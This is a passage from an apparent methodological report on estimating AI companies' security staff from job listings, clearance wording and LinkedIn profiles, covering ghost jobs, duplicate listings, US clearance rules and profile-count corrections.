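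Jobera also attached the xAI listing to the wrong company, a firm founded in 2014 with 30 employees and a Moroccan web address. Simplify lists xAI as having between 1,001 and 5,000 employees. Another site, findroles.com, names the recruiting site ZipRecruiter as the employer for xAI's *Application Security Engineer, X*. A search for xAI as the employer would miss these listings, so such errors usually lower xAI's count. They can raise it in a file that combines several sites, because a program that looks for duplicates only among listings from the same employer would miss the mislabelled copies. Using the wrong firm's 30 employees would also greatly overstate xAI's openings per employee.

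### How common ghost jobs are

The main academic estimate of ghost jobs comes from *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024), which defines a ghost job as an opening with no immediate or reasonably foreseeable vacancy. The definition includes advertisements that a company runs to keep a supply of candidates, and excludes jobs that simply take a long time to fill. Ng collected 269,347 English-language interview reviews of 1,199 companies that job seekers had posted on Glassdoor. Ng used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 2,000 of the reviews as suggesting a ghost job or not, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. The smaller model marked 21% of them as signs of a ghost job, while a search for telltale keywords marked 1.6%.

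Ng prefers the higher figure, partly because it is closer to an industry economist's estimate that half of postings don't lead to a hire. That is a weak reason, because the economist counted every posting without a hire, whatever the employer intended. The model also marked 74.8% of the reviews of negative experiences. Ng takes this as a sign that it works, but it could equally mean that the model recognises disappointed applicants. Ng accepts that some of these companies may have hired someone else. The reviews aren't enough to confirm that any particular job was a ghost job, so Ng's "up to 21%" is best read as an upper limit.

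Most other figures come from companies that sell services to recruiters or job seekers. JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* reports one from Greenhouse. MyPerfectResume's *The Ghost Job Economy* comes from a résumé service, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Ghost Jobs* gives its results for June 2025. Enhancv's *The Phantom Market* is a survey of 1,000 US job seekers, and the ABA Journal reports a survey about employers. Their percentages look comparable but measure different things:

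| Source | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Interview reviews that suggest a ghost job | 1.6% or 21%, depending on the method |
| Greenhouse, reported by JobMentis | Postings per quarter that nobody fills | 18–22% |
| MyPerfectResume | Gap between US job openings and hires in June 2025 | 30%, or 48% in the information sector |
| Survey reported by the ABA Journal | Employers that posted a job in 2024 with no intention of filling it | 40% |
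| Enhancv | Job seekers who applied for a job they later found never existed | 47% |

Only the first two figures are even roughly shares of individual openings. Even Greenhouse's figure probably overstates ghost jobs, because a company can fail to fill a job it wanted to fill. The employer survey counts a company with one ghost job among a thousand postings the same as a company whose postings are all ghost jobs. Enhancv's 47% could reflect a very low rate of fake jobs, because someone who applies for 63 jobs has a 47% chance of meeting at least one fake even if only 1% are fake.

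MyPerfectResume's method is the weakest because it compares national totals of openings and hires instead of tracking individual postings. CPA Practice Advisor notes that hires in construction and hospitality often match or exceed openings. In those cases, subtracting hires from openings would give a ghost job rate of zero or less.

Some people in the business think the problem is overstated. LinkUp's *The Absurd Myth of 'Ghost Jobs'* argues that only 7% of the listings employers removed had been up for more than six months. But a removed listing was not necessarily filled, and LinkUp sells job-listing data, so it has a commercial interest in listings being reliable. A recruiter quoted in 2024 by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, suspected that outdated advertisements were a main cause of ghost jobs, since paid ones often stay up until they expire. This is another reason to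 count listings on a company's own job board.

None of these sources gives a rate for AI companies. Ng found high rates in software and for skilled jobs, and the highest in companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, recently outgrew that group. One job site found 29 Anthropic security listings in July 2026. One of Ng's two figures would remove about six of them, and the other would remove less than one. Reporting that range makes more sense than subtracting either number.

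### Hires that listings miss

Listings can also understate hiring. Another anonymous commenter on sp1982's article described an employer that kept one posting open for more than four years and hired over 100 people through it. This is only an anecdote, but Anthropic might be doing something similar on a smaller scale with its application security listing.

Companies also hire people without advertising. *Job postings aren't jobs* cites research on US government survey data by Steven Davis and colleagues, who found that workplaces with no vacancies at the end of a month account for more than 40% of hires in the next month. Some of those workplaces will have advertised and filled a job within the month, so the share of jobs that employers never advertise is lower than this figure. The figure also covers the whole economy, including shops and restaurants that hire in a few days. For specialised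 security jobs, the unadvertised share may be much smaller, or it may consist mostly of senior people whom a company approaches directly, and job listings alone can't show which.

### From 14 records to between 7 and 9 jobs

This example applies these checks to 14 real records. They date from November 2024 to November 2026, so the result is not a count of openings on any one day.

| Job | Records | Distinct jobs | Reason |
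|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, industrial security officer | 2 | 1 or 2 | Nearly the same text, but two cities and different vetting |
| OpenAI, Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security | 2 | 1 | Same text at two addresses |
| OpenAI, Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security | 1 | 1 | Similar title to the software job, but different duties |
| xAI, Application Security Engineer | 3 | 1 | Original listing and copies on Jobera and Simplify |
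| xAI, governance, risk and compliance | 2 | 1 | Same record number under a new title |
| xAI, Application Security Engineer, X | 1 | 0 or 1 | Possibly another version of the application security job |
| Anthropic, Staff+ Application Security Engineer | 2 | 1 | Original listing and a copy on Fast AI Jobs |
| Anthropic, Security Engineer, Corporate Security | 1 | 1 | Four cities under one internal job id |
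| Total | 14 | 7 to 9 | |

Counting every record gives 14 jobs, counting different titles gives 10, and reading the listings gives 7 to 9. OpenAI's listings make 9 slightly more likely, because its two officer listings are probably separate jobs. The application security listings at Anthropic and xAI stay in the total, but the researcher should mark them as long-running. If both are candidate pools with no vacancy, the range falls to 5 to 7. If Anthropic has been hiring through its listing all along, even 9 undercounts the hires.

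## What clearance requirements in postings show

Some job postings require a US government clearance to see classified information. Most of these jobs serve government customers, so they are weak evidence of how well a company protects its models, including from foreign spies. They are better evidence that the company is entering classified work, and of roughly when and where.

### How people and companies become eligible

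Clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some classified information also requires special approval, according to DCSA's *FAQs*, a guide from the US agency that handles clearances for private companies. This includes Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and information in Special Access Programs (SAPs). "TS/SCI" in a listing means a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. Some agencies also require a polygraph. A counterintelligence polygraph covers subjects such as spying and foreign contacts, while a full-scope one adds questions about personal conduct.

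People can't apply for a clearance themselves. An employer first decides that someone needs classified information for a classified contract, then asks the government to investigate that person, and only the government can grant the clearance. Federal rules (32 CFR Part 117) require companies to keep these requests to the minimum number of people they need and forbid them from building up "a cache of cleared employees". People who aren't US citizens can get limited access in rare cases, but never to Top Secret information.

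A company can request a clearance investigation after someone accepts a written offer but before they start work. An employer that requires an active clearance therefore probably needs someone who can begin classified work immediately, or doesn't want to wait for the result.

The company also needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, and can't apply for that either. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor the company, and can do so while it is still bidding for a contract. The company must be organised and located in the United States, its key officials must hold clearances, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. The government assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately.

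The same section forbids companies from using a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, but lets them advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Job listings are therefore one of the few places where outsiders can see that a company does classified work.

### The officers a cleared company must appoint

Some security listings exist because the rules require someone to do the job. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* sets out three posts that every cleared company must fill:

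- A senior management official is accountable for the company's classified operations.
- A facility security officer supervises the security measures that the rules require.
- An insider threat program senior official runs a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access.

A company that processes classified information on computers at its own site must also appoint an information system security manager.

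One employee may hold more than one of these posts, and the senior management official is often an executive with other duties. A company needs a facility security officer whether it has ten cleared employees or a thousand, so a job posting for that role is almost no evidence of the security team's size.

Government customers can require additional officers. The abbreviations in OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* listing stand for contractor special security officer and contractor program security officer, two roles that customers designate. The manager will run security for OpenAI's SCI and SAP work. OpenAI's two industrial security listings, which differ mainly in city and vetting, use the same abbreviations.

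### What the listings ask for

The strictest listings accept only applicants with an active clearance. OpenAI's special programs manager must already have Top Secret eligibility, SCI access and a current counterintelligence polygraph. xAI's *Facility Security Officer* listing, now closed, required an active Top Secret or TS/SCI clearance. Google's nearest equivalents are at Google Public Sector, its subsidiary that sells to US government bodies. Google required an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph for its *Corporate Facility Security Officer Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer* and for a more junior programme security job that Google (2026) advertised in March.

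Other postings accept people who could get a clearance later. In February 2026, xAI advertised for a security engineer to work on Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud service for US public bodies, and asked for an active clearance "or eligibility to obtain one". Since nobody can obtain a clearance without an employer's request, "eligibility" probably means being a US citizen with nothing obvious in one's background to prevent it.

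Other postings list a clearance only as an advantage. Anthropic's posting for a Threat Collections Engineer puts "A Top Secret Clearance" last among the things that strong candidates "may also have". Its posting for a *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector*, a governance, risk and compliance job, treats Secret, Top Secret and TS/SCI clearances the same way. xAI listed a clearance as a preferred skill for its own compliance job in January 2026. Meta's closest match is *Partner Engineer, Government*, which lists an "Existing security clearance" among its preferred qualifications.

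OpenAI's usual wording is harder to classify. Its *Personnel Security Specialist* listing puts active Top Secret eligibility and SCI access under the heading "You might thrive in this role if you", which sounds optional, but the special programs listing repeats its compulsory clearance under the same heading. The industrial security listing for Washington lists preferred qualifications separately, so the clearance in its main list is probably compulsory.

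| Employer | Job | Clearance wording | Main purpose of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior Special Programs Security Manager | Required | Run security for classified programmes |
| xAI | Facility Security Officer | Required | Manage clearances and secure sites |
| Google | Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer | Required | Support Google Public Sector's cleared staff |
| OpenAI | Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC | Probably required | Build and run secure sites for government work |
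| OpenAI | Personnel Security Specialist | Unclear | Process clearances and access requests |
| OpenAI | Forward Deployed Security Engineer | Unclear, no level given | Secure public-sector customers' deployments |
| OpenAI | Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government | Unclear | Build cyber tools with government customers |
| xAI | Security Engineer, Azure Government | Eligibility accepted | Secure xAI's cloud systems |
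| xAI | Security Engineer, Governance Risk Compliance | Preferred | Set and check company-wide controls |
| Anthropic | Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector | Preferred | Win government approval for Anthropic's systems |
| Anthropic | Threat Collections Engineer | Preferred | Detect abuse of Anthropic's models |
| Meta | Partner Engineer, Government | Preferred, no level given | Support partners, outside security |

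A search for "clearance" would return 11 of the 12 jobs without distinguishing strict requirements from looser ones. It would miss OpenAI's special programs manager job, which has one of the strictest requirements, because the listing uses the phrase "active Top Secret eligibility" instead. Searching for "active" near "clearance" wouldn't help much, because those words also appear together in the Azure listing and both compliance listings, where an applicant without a clearance could still get the job.

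### Which jobs protect the company's own systems

Seven of the 12 jobs probably belong in their company's security total under the working definition: OpenAI's special programs manager, industrial security officer and personnel security specialist; all three xAI jobs; and Anthropic's compliance specialist. Google's officer may also be security staff, but the job is at Google Public Sector, and the listing doesn't mention DeepMind.

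A job can count toward the total even if it does little to protect models. OpenAI's special programs manager will open and run secure rooms, brief people on the rules for handling classified material, and deal with government inspectors. The personnel security specialist will keep records in government databases, arrange visits, and guide employees through forms. Both jobs protect information and premises, but neither listing mentions model weights or the computers that store them.

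xAI's Azure engineer is the clearest case of someone who would protect the company's own systems. The duties include controlling who can log in, encrypting data, hunting for intruders and responding to incidents. They cover commercial deployments as well as government ones. xAI's compliance job also reaches across the company, with responsibility for risk assessments and security controls, although xAI says it needs the person particularly as it expands into government.

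The job of Anthropic's compliance specialist is to get federal approval for the company's cloud systems, including at the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret. Meeting those standards should strengthen the systems that government customers use. How much it improves security elsewhere at Anthropic depends on whether the company applies the same controls there.

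Some cleared jobs are clearly outside the security team. OpenAI asks for a TS/SCI clearance and a full-scope polygraph for its *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government* job, as strict a combination as any in the table. The engineer will work at customers' sites in Maryland, building tools that help those customers find software flaws and track attackers. Clearances also matter in lobbying and sales. Forbes' *Meta Is Recruiting Former Pentagon Officials As It Ramps Up Military Ambitions* (2025) reported that Meta wanted two public policy managers, preferably with a clearance, as part of a push for government contracts.

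### Whether clearances signal strong protection

Clearances may be a good sign because of the experience that usually comes with them. Many people with high clearances have worked where foreign intelligence services were a daily concern, and AI companies could face the same attackers. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), a warning from a US counterintelligence body, describes foreign agents posing as headhunters and consulting firms to recruit people with government backgrounds. A spy who wanted model weights could approach an AI researcher in the same way, so someone who has dealt with such approaches before would be useful to an AI company.

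The companies do ask for this kind of experience in some listings. Google asks for seven years of experience leading personnel security and insider threat or counterintelligence programmes in one version of its *Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer, Public Sector* listing. OpenAI's industrial security officer in Washington will support an insider threat programme and help to protect "sensitive R&D initiatives" as well as government projects. This is probably the best evidence in these listings that cleared staff might help to protect OpenAI's research.

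According to DCSA, the purpose of a security clearance is to determine whether someone is able and willing to protect classified information, based on their loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability. It doesn't measure skill, and a cleared person may never have secured a computer network. The experience that AI companies need comes from particular jobs, so the other qualifications in a listing are more informative than the clearance.

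The rules also tie clearances to classified work. A company has no grounds to request a clearance for an engineer whose only task is to stop people from copying model weights, unless a classified contract requires that engineer to see secret information. A company could therefore protect its models very well without any cleared staff, or have dozens of cleared staff for its classified contracts while defending its main research systems poorly.

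Even when classified work leads to better security, the improvement may not spread to the rest of the company. xAI's facility security officer was to hire physical and information security staff who would "liaise with xAI's non-USG counterparts", meaning the people who do similar work outside the government business, so xAI evidently expected to have two groups. If xAI keeps a copy of Grok's weights in a government cloud, the government group could protect that copy very well, but a thief could still get the whole model by taking another copy from an ordinary research system.

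A clearance requirement alone is therefore weak evidence of strong model protection. It is stronger evidence when the listing also describes work on the company's own systems, as xAI's Azure listing does. Of these 12 jobs, the three that most plainly require a clearance all involve running classified programmes, while the job closest to ordinary protection of company systems accepts people without one. The sample is small and includes only listings that require or favour a clearance, so the pattern may not hold for every job on the companies' boards.

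### Entry, timing and place

Clearance wording is better evidence of a company's business plans. A listing for a facility security officer shows that a company has a facility clearance, is trying to get one or at least expects to need one. xAI's listing suggests the company was still adding to its classified operations. The officer would search for suitable secure rooms, handle the facility clearance paperwork and expand the cleared workforce "at pace with our USG business".

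Posting dates give only a rough idea of when classified work begins. xAI advertised its compliance job on 14 January 2026 and its Azure job on 12 February, so it was preparing systems for government use by early that year. Classified work could have begun earlier, or much later. A company needs a cleared facility security officer before it can get its own clearance, so it may advertise that job well before classified work begins. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board's blog, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline" for the process and says the agency returns 67% of application packages as incomplete. Listings can also be for replacements. When Google Public Sector advertised for a corporate facility security officer, the work already covered several legal entities, so that listing doesn't show when Google's classified work began.

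Locations are more reliable, particularly when the duties explain why someone has to be there. xAI's officer had to be able to reach a secure site within 30 minutes, which suggests a site near Palo Alto or San Francisco, or plans for one. Google's March listing is in Reston, Virginia, and OpenAI's special programs job can be in San Francisco or Washington. But the workplace may belong to the customer, so OpenAI's cyber engineer job in Maryland doesn't show that OpenAI has its own secure site there.

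### Why the wording gives no number of cleared staff

There is no fixed ratio of security officers to the people they look after. The rules require a company to keep "sufficient authorized and cleared employees" to meet its obligations, but set no number. OpenAI says its personnel security specialist will handle a "high-volume" queue, but the queue includes visits, briefings and departures as well as new clearances. A thousand cases a year could come from 50 employees with 20 cases each or from 500 with two each.

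Listings also miss some cleared staff, because a company can request a clearance for an engineer it already employs without posting a job. They can also overcount, because a company that lists a clearance as preferred may hire someone who never gets one. The number of cleared staff can fall without anyone leaving, since DCSA tells facility security officers to keep reviewing how many people hold clearances and to reduce the number where possible. Even an accurate count of cleared staff would not give the size of the security team, because it would include the engineers, salespeople and managers who work on classified contracts.

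Professional profiles can't fill this gap, because people may leave their clearances off them. In the United States, people are generally free to mention a clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, says that holding one isn't classified information, and Taylor (2022), in *Federal workers are advertising their security clearances on LinkedIn*, found several Americans who displayed TS/SCI on their profiles. But NCSC urges caution, because posting a clearance can attract foreign agents. Other governments are stricter. Britain's defence ministry told its staff in 2022 to remove these details, and AGSVA, Australia's vetting agency, says that clearance holders must not show their level on any social media platform. A LinkedIn search for "TS/SCI" would therefore find only people who chose to mention it, and a list of their names would be useful to foreign spies.

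## Counting security staff from professional profiles

Professional profiles are the most direct public evidence of a security team's current size, because they identify people who say they already work on it. But people update their profiles late, and some have none, so the number of matching profiles is only a first estimate.

### Searching LinkedIn or buying the data

The cheapest method is to search LinkedIn for people who list a particular employer and have a security title. The researcher can read each profile before counting it, which improves precision. But the work is slow, and the researcher has to repeat it for every company and date.

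LinkedIn's advertising tool estimates how many members match an audience the advertiser describes, so it can give a count without anyone opening a profile. It is poorly suited to small teams because LinkedIn gives no estimate for audiences of fewer than 300 people, as *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) explains. A blank result for security staff at one company would still suggest that fewer than 300 members fit the description.

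The other option is to buy data from firms such as Revelio Labs or Lightcast, which collect and clean profiles and job postings in bulk. The *Revelio Labs* catalogue page from WRDS, a service that supplies data to universities, describes a dataset of more than 1.1 billion profiles and 4.5 million companies, updated monthly and going back to 2007. A buyer can therefore follow a team over several years, which someone who starts searching LinkedIn today can do only roughly, from the dates on current profiles.

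Revelio also publishes free monthly statistics, but they are too coarse for estimating the size of a company's security team. They cover the United States by state, sector and broad occupational group, and the group that includes information security analysts also includes programmers and mathematicians.

### From profiles to a headcount

Vendors and careful amateurs follow much the same steps, starting with matching employer names. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* describes linking different names for one company, such as "Bank of America" and "BofA", to a single identifier. Revelio counts subsidiaries as part of the parent company unless the buyer asks for them separately. A buyer who doesn't ask could receive data for all of Alphabet, Google's parent, instead of DeepMind, or all of SpaceX instead of xAI.

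The researcher then keeps only current jobs. In *The Missing Link?*, a study of whether LinkedIn data can show the make-up of individual companies' workforces, Berry, Maloney and Neumark (2024) bought profiles for seven companies from a firm called Proxycurl. The data covered everyone who had ever worked at each company, unless they had deleted the information. At a firm with high turnover, counting all of those people could give a number far larger than the current workforce.

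Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains how the company maps job titles to occupations. The company removes words such as "senior" and "principal" from a title, then uses a language model to turn the title into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the job description, the person's skills and their career history, and takes a weighted average of the lists. It then compares the result with descriptions of standard occupations in O*NET, a US government database, and chooses the closest. Someone whose profile says only "manager" can therefore be assigned to a technical occupation if their earlier jobs were in software.

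Revelio removes fake profiles by looking for signs such as too few connections for the person's seniority, long inactivity, numbers in the name, or missing dates. It also looks for people with more than one profile by comparing names, education and work history. Someone searching by hand can check for the same signs, especially profiles that haven't changed for years.

The last step is to adjust for people who have no profile. Revelio Labs would count each engineer it finds as 1.1 people if engineers had a 90% chance of having a profile, and each nurse as four if nurses had a 25% chance. These percentages are examples from Revelio's documents and don't describe security staff. Revelio also adjusts for individual companies by comparing the number of profiles it finds with an outside figure, such as the headcount in an annual report. A company with 5,000 employees and 4,000 profiles would have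 a multiplier of 1.25. Applying that multiplier to the security team assumes that security staff are as likely to have profiles as the company's other employees, which outsiders don't know to be true.

### How CSET counted AI developers

A study of AI developers shows how this mapping works in practice and how much the definition matters. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used job postings and profiles from Lightcast to estimate how many people in the United States contribute directly to building AI systems.

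Experts first labelled 1,023 job postings by hand, judging mostly by title and duties, and marked 230 as AI development jobs. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough rules for identifying these jobs. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted towards the label, and the title "attorney" counted against it. Software combined the rules to label 50,000 postings, which the researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier found 1.6 million AI development postings from January 2010 to February 2026, about 0.3% of all postings in that period.

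Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers by multiplying the number of people employed in each occupation by the share of that occupation's job postings that were for AI development. That share was about 52% for data scientists and 94% for machine learning engineers, so a city with 1,000 data scientists and 100 machine learning engineers would have an estimated 520 + 94 = 614 AI developers in those two occupations. Adding up all occupations gave 519,000 people in March 2026. CSET's older method, which relied on occupation alone, would have given nearly 28 million, more than 50 times as many.

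CSET explains that counting whole occupations can overcount, by including everyone in an occupation when only some of them do the work, and undercount, by leaving out people who do the work in other occupations. For example, counting everyone in IT at Meta as security staff would include people who don't work on security, and counting only "security engineers" at Anthropic would miss security staff with other job titles.

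The new method's weak point is its assumption that the mix of jobs a company advertises resembles the mix of jobs its staff already have. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption seems especially doubtful for a single company that is growing fast. If a company has just decided to expand its security team, security will make up a much larger share of its listings than of its staff.

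They tested their classifier on 108 postings. Their published percentages imply that it marked 50 as AI development jobs, 43 of them correctly (86.0% precision), and that it found 43 of the 45 real ones (95.6% coverage). With only 50 marked postings, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Precision can also change a lot with the mix of jobs, and about 42% of the test postings were AI development jobs, compared with less than 1% in the job market as a whole. Anyone counting security staff should therefore read a sample of the profiles their own search returned rather than borrow a precision figure from another study.

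### How profiles compare with official figures

Revelio's US sample has about 104 million profiles, or about 65% of the country's workforce. It overrepresents white-collar workers, city dwellers and employees of large firms, and underrepresents manual and rural workers. This mostly helps when counting staff at AI companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data to study companies that employ programmers, describes coverage as particularly good in information technology and among professional, scientific and technical workers in North America and Europe. Coverage is thinner in other regions, so the study includes only firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe.

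Revelio Labs compared its monthly changes in US employment with those in the government's survey of employers, and its document gives the correlation as 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another. The government's own surveys of employers and households had a correlation of only 0.31 with each other. This suggests that weighted profiles track national employment fairly well, though the evidence comes from a company that sells them. But the test covers monthly changes across the whole economy, so an error of 50 people in one company's security team would not noticeably affect the result.

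Most independent comparisons check proportions. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* (2018) compared the ratio of men to women in LinkedIn's advertising estimates with US government data. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) made a similar comparison for Italy and concluded that the estimates were reliable, although people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Berry and colleagues checked LinkedIn data against a US census survey and companies' own diversity reports, and found that it gave "reasonably reliable" measures of workforce make-up by race, ethnicity and gender.

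These results lend some support to using profiles to estimate what share of a company's staff work in security. They lend less support to treating the number of security profiles as the number of security staff, because LinkedIn data could show the right proportions while missing 40% of the workforce, if the missing people resembled the rest. Even the share could be wrong if security staff avoid LinkedIn more than their colleagues do, and a comparison of men and women wouldn't reveal that.

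Country matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Revelio has detailed occupational figures only for the United States and uses international statistics to extend them to other countries, assuming that the effects of country and occupation are independent. If British security engineers are unusually likely or unlikely to have profiles compared with other British workers, their weight will be wrong. The OECD's *LinkedIn data* page also warns that a country's LinkedIn coverage can affect measures of how concentrated AI talent is there. In Egypt, for example, *Using Professional Social Networking as an Innovative Method for Data Extraction* (2014) found only 10–12% of the computing graduates of eight universities on LinkedIn, though that figure is now old.

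Coverage by seniority is harder to measure. Vendors sort people into levels from entry-level to senior executive, but the comparisons with official data report age, which is a rough substitute for seniority. If profiles over-represent younger workers at AI companies too, a count could miss some of the experienced people who run a security programme.

### Generic job titles

Some AI companies give many of their engineers and researchers the title "Member of Technical Staff". A search for security titles misses any security engineer with that title, which lowers the count. Including everyone with the title would make the count far too high, because most of them don't work on security.

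No one seems to have published a measurement of how many security staff have generic titles. On the list of Anthropic openings from May 2026, 10 of the 12 jobs protecting the company had "security" in the title, so generic titles may be only a modest problem there. But employees don't have to use their official title on their profile, and some may prefer a vaguer one.

CSET's method could help here. As an invented example, suppose 800 people at a company call themselves Member of Technical Staff, and 3% of the company's listings with that title are for security work. Then about 24 of the 800 would be security staff. This estimate depends on the same doubtful assumption that listings resemble existing staff.

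Searching for skills can find security staff with generic titles, but it also brings in more people who don't belong. *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (Roca, 2019), written at Microsoft and LinkedIn, warns that some users add "trendy" skills without any training or experience. Skill-based totals also tend to include people outside the job being counted. The State of AI (2026) traces one widely reported figure, 751,000 AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada, to an analysis of LinkedIn data by the property firm CBRE. CSET's 519,000 covers only the United States, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a person can have AI skills without building AI systems. Similarly, many ordinary software engineers could truthfully list network security as a skill.

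### Security staff who keep out of sight

People often assume that security staff are under-represented on LinkedIn. Security staff know that spies and criminals use the site to find targets, so the count may miss some who have no profile, leave out their employer or describe their work vaguely.

This belief is based on reasoning, not data. None of the comparisons above measures how many security staff have profiles, let alone at AI companies. It could also be wrong, because security engineers are technical workers in a competitive job market, and technical workers are more visible on LinkedIn than most people. Rathinam and Kinoshita think that overlooking people without an online presence is less of a problem in a highly technical field like AI. But they were writing about AI developers, who have less reason to hide, so their view may not apply to security staff.

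Measuring the gap would require a second list that includes people whether or not they have profiles. *Some are observed, all leave traces* (2023), a study of senior French civil servants, combined LinkedIn profiles with such a list, the French state's official journal, which records appointments to many top public posts. Private companies publish no equivalent for their security staff. Only the employer could easily compare its payroll with LinkedIn.

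### Late updates

People can be slow to update their profiles when they start or leave a job, so a count can miss new employees and include former ones. Revelio Labs says the delay is especially long after layoffs. Data vendors add a further delay because they revisit each profile only periodically.

In a growing company, new employees who haven't yet updated their profiles will usually outnumber former employees who still list the company, so the count will be too low. The error could be large at OpenAI, which planned to almost double its headcount during 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Suppose a security team grows steadily from 100 to 200 people over a year, nobody leaves, and new employees take three months to update their profiles. At the end of the year, profiles would show only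 175 people.

Revelio corrects for delays in profile updates by comparing old snapshots with newer ones. If a January snapshot showed 10 people who joined in December and a June snapshot showed 16, the January snapshot had missed 6 of the 16. The company's model uses such gaps to predict which recent moves haven't appeared yet. It should work better for a large workforce than for a security team that hires five people a month, where one person updating late changes the ratio a lot.

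### False and duplicate profiles

False profiles, duplicates and real people who claim a job they don't have all raise the count. LinkedIn accounts don't correspond one-to-one with workers. Berry and colleagues note that LinkedIn claims 200 million active US users, while Revelio's figures imply a US workforce of about 160 million. Some of the extra users must be students, retired people or others without a job, so the gap doesn't show how many accounts are fake.

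No source gives a rate of false profiles for AI companies, and studies of how to detect them can't supply one. For example, *Identifying Fake Profiles in LinkedIn* (2020) tested its method on 40 legitimate and 34 fake profiles that the researchers had assembled, so the proportion of fakes doesn't show how common they are on LinkedIn. A researcher counting a few hundred security profiles can read them all and remove the obvious fakes, but a real security engineer who falsely claims to work at Anthropic is harder to spot.

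### Staff at Google and Meta

A profile may list only "Security engineer at Google", so a researcher can't tell from it whether the person protects DeepMind's models. The researcher must therefore choose, as described earlier, between a DeepMind-only count that is too low and a Google-wide count that is far too high. The same problem arises with Meta and its AI groups.

Even purchased data can separate a subsidiary's staff from its parent company's only when employees name the subsidiary. There is no measurement of how many of Google's or Meta's security staff protect AI models. An accurate report would give the number of security staff who name the AI subsidiary as a minimum and say that the team protecting the models is larger by an unknown amount.

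### A worked correction

This example applies the formula from the first section to a profile count, with invented inputs. Suppose a search finds 180 matching profiles, a careful reading suggests that 85% of them are correct, and the researcher thinks that the search found 60% of the real team:

180 × 0.85 ÷ 0.60 = 255 people

The search found 153 real security staff and 27 people who didn't belong, and it missed 102 members of the team. The result changes as follows with different assumptions:

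| Precision | Coverage 40% | Coverage 60% | Coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 338 | 225 | 169 |
| 85% | 383 | 255 | 191 |
| 95% | 428 | 285 | 214 |

At 85% precision, the estimate ranges from 191 to 383 depending on coverage. Lowering coverage from 60% to 40% adds 128 people, while raising it to 80% removes only 64. Uncertainty about coverage therefore leaves more room for error above the central estimate than below it.

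With Revelio's illustrative 90% coverage for engineers, the same 180 profiles would give an estimate of 170 people, 85 fewer than at 60%. The difference comes entirely from assuming that security staff are as visible as other engineers rather than much less visible.

Each error should count toward either precision or coverage, not both. Fakes, duplicates, former employees and people in other jobs reduce precision. Missing profiles, generic titles and new employees who haven't updated their profiles reduce coverage. It is easy to correct for the same error twice, especially with bought data. A vendor's weighted headcount is already adjusted for people without profiles, so dividing it by a coverage figure that also adjusts for them would make the estimate too high. It's safer to ask the vendor for unweighted numbers.

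### The nearest published counts

No one appears to have published a profile-based count of security staff at any of the five employers. The closest is an estimate of safety staff in Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, which Mint also ran in India as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After the companies declined to give her numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

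Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4% of the total. The safety work it counted included keeping AI tools secure, so the 373 probably include some security staff, but the column reporting the count doesn't give a separate figure for them or cover Meta.

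The method has errors in both directions. Glass.ai deliberately included people with generic titles such as Member of Technical Staff, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people in bug bounty programmes, which pay non-employees for reporting flaws. But according to the column, the search probably also missed some relevant staff, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its people who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the three companies offered a better number, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from missing people and how much from the definition of who counts.

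The court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI provided a partial check on the estimate. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, said about 200 people work on safety at the company. The groups he described work on guardrails, evaluations, dangerous capabilities, alignment with human values, rules for model behaviour and investigations. If Glass.ai's count included all 200, it would leave only 54 at DeepMind and xAI combined. Glass.ai may have missed people at OpenAI, or the two counts may define safety differently.

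Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at DeepMind.

| Source | Who is counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai, in Olson's column | Safety-related staff at four companies | Profiles, websites and news | 373 |
| Glass.ai, in the same column | Safety-related staff at Anthropic | Profiles, websites and news | 119 |
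| Kolter | Safety staff at OpenAI | Board member's account | About 200 |
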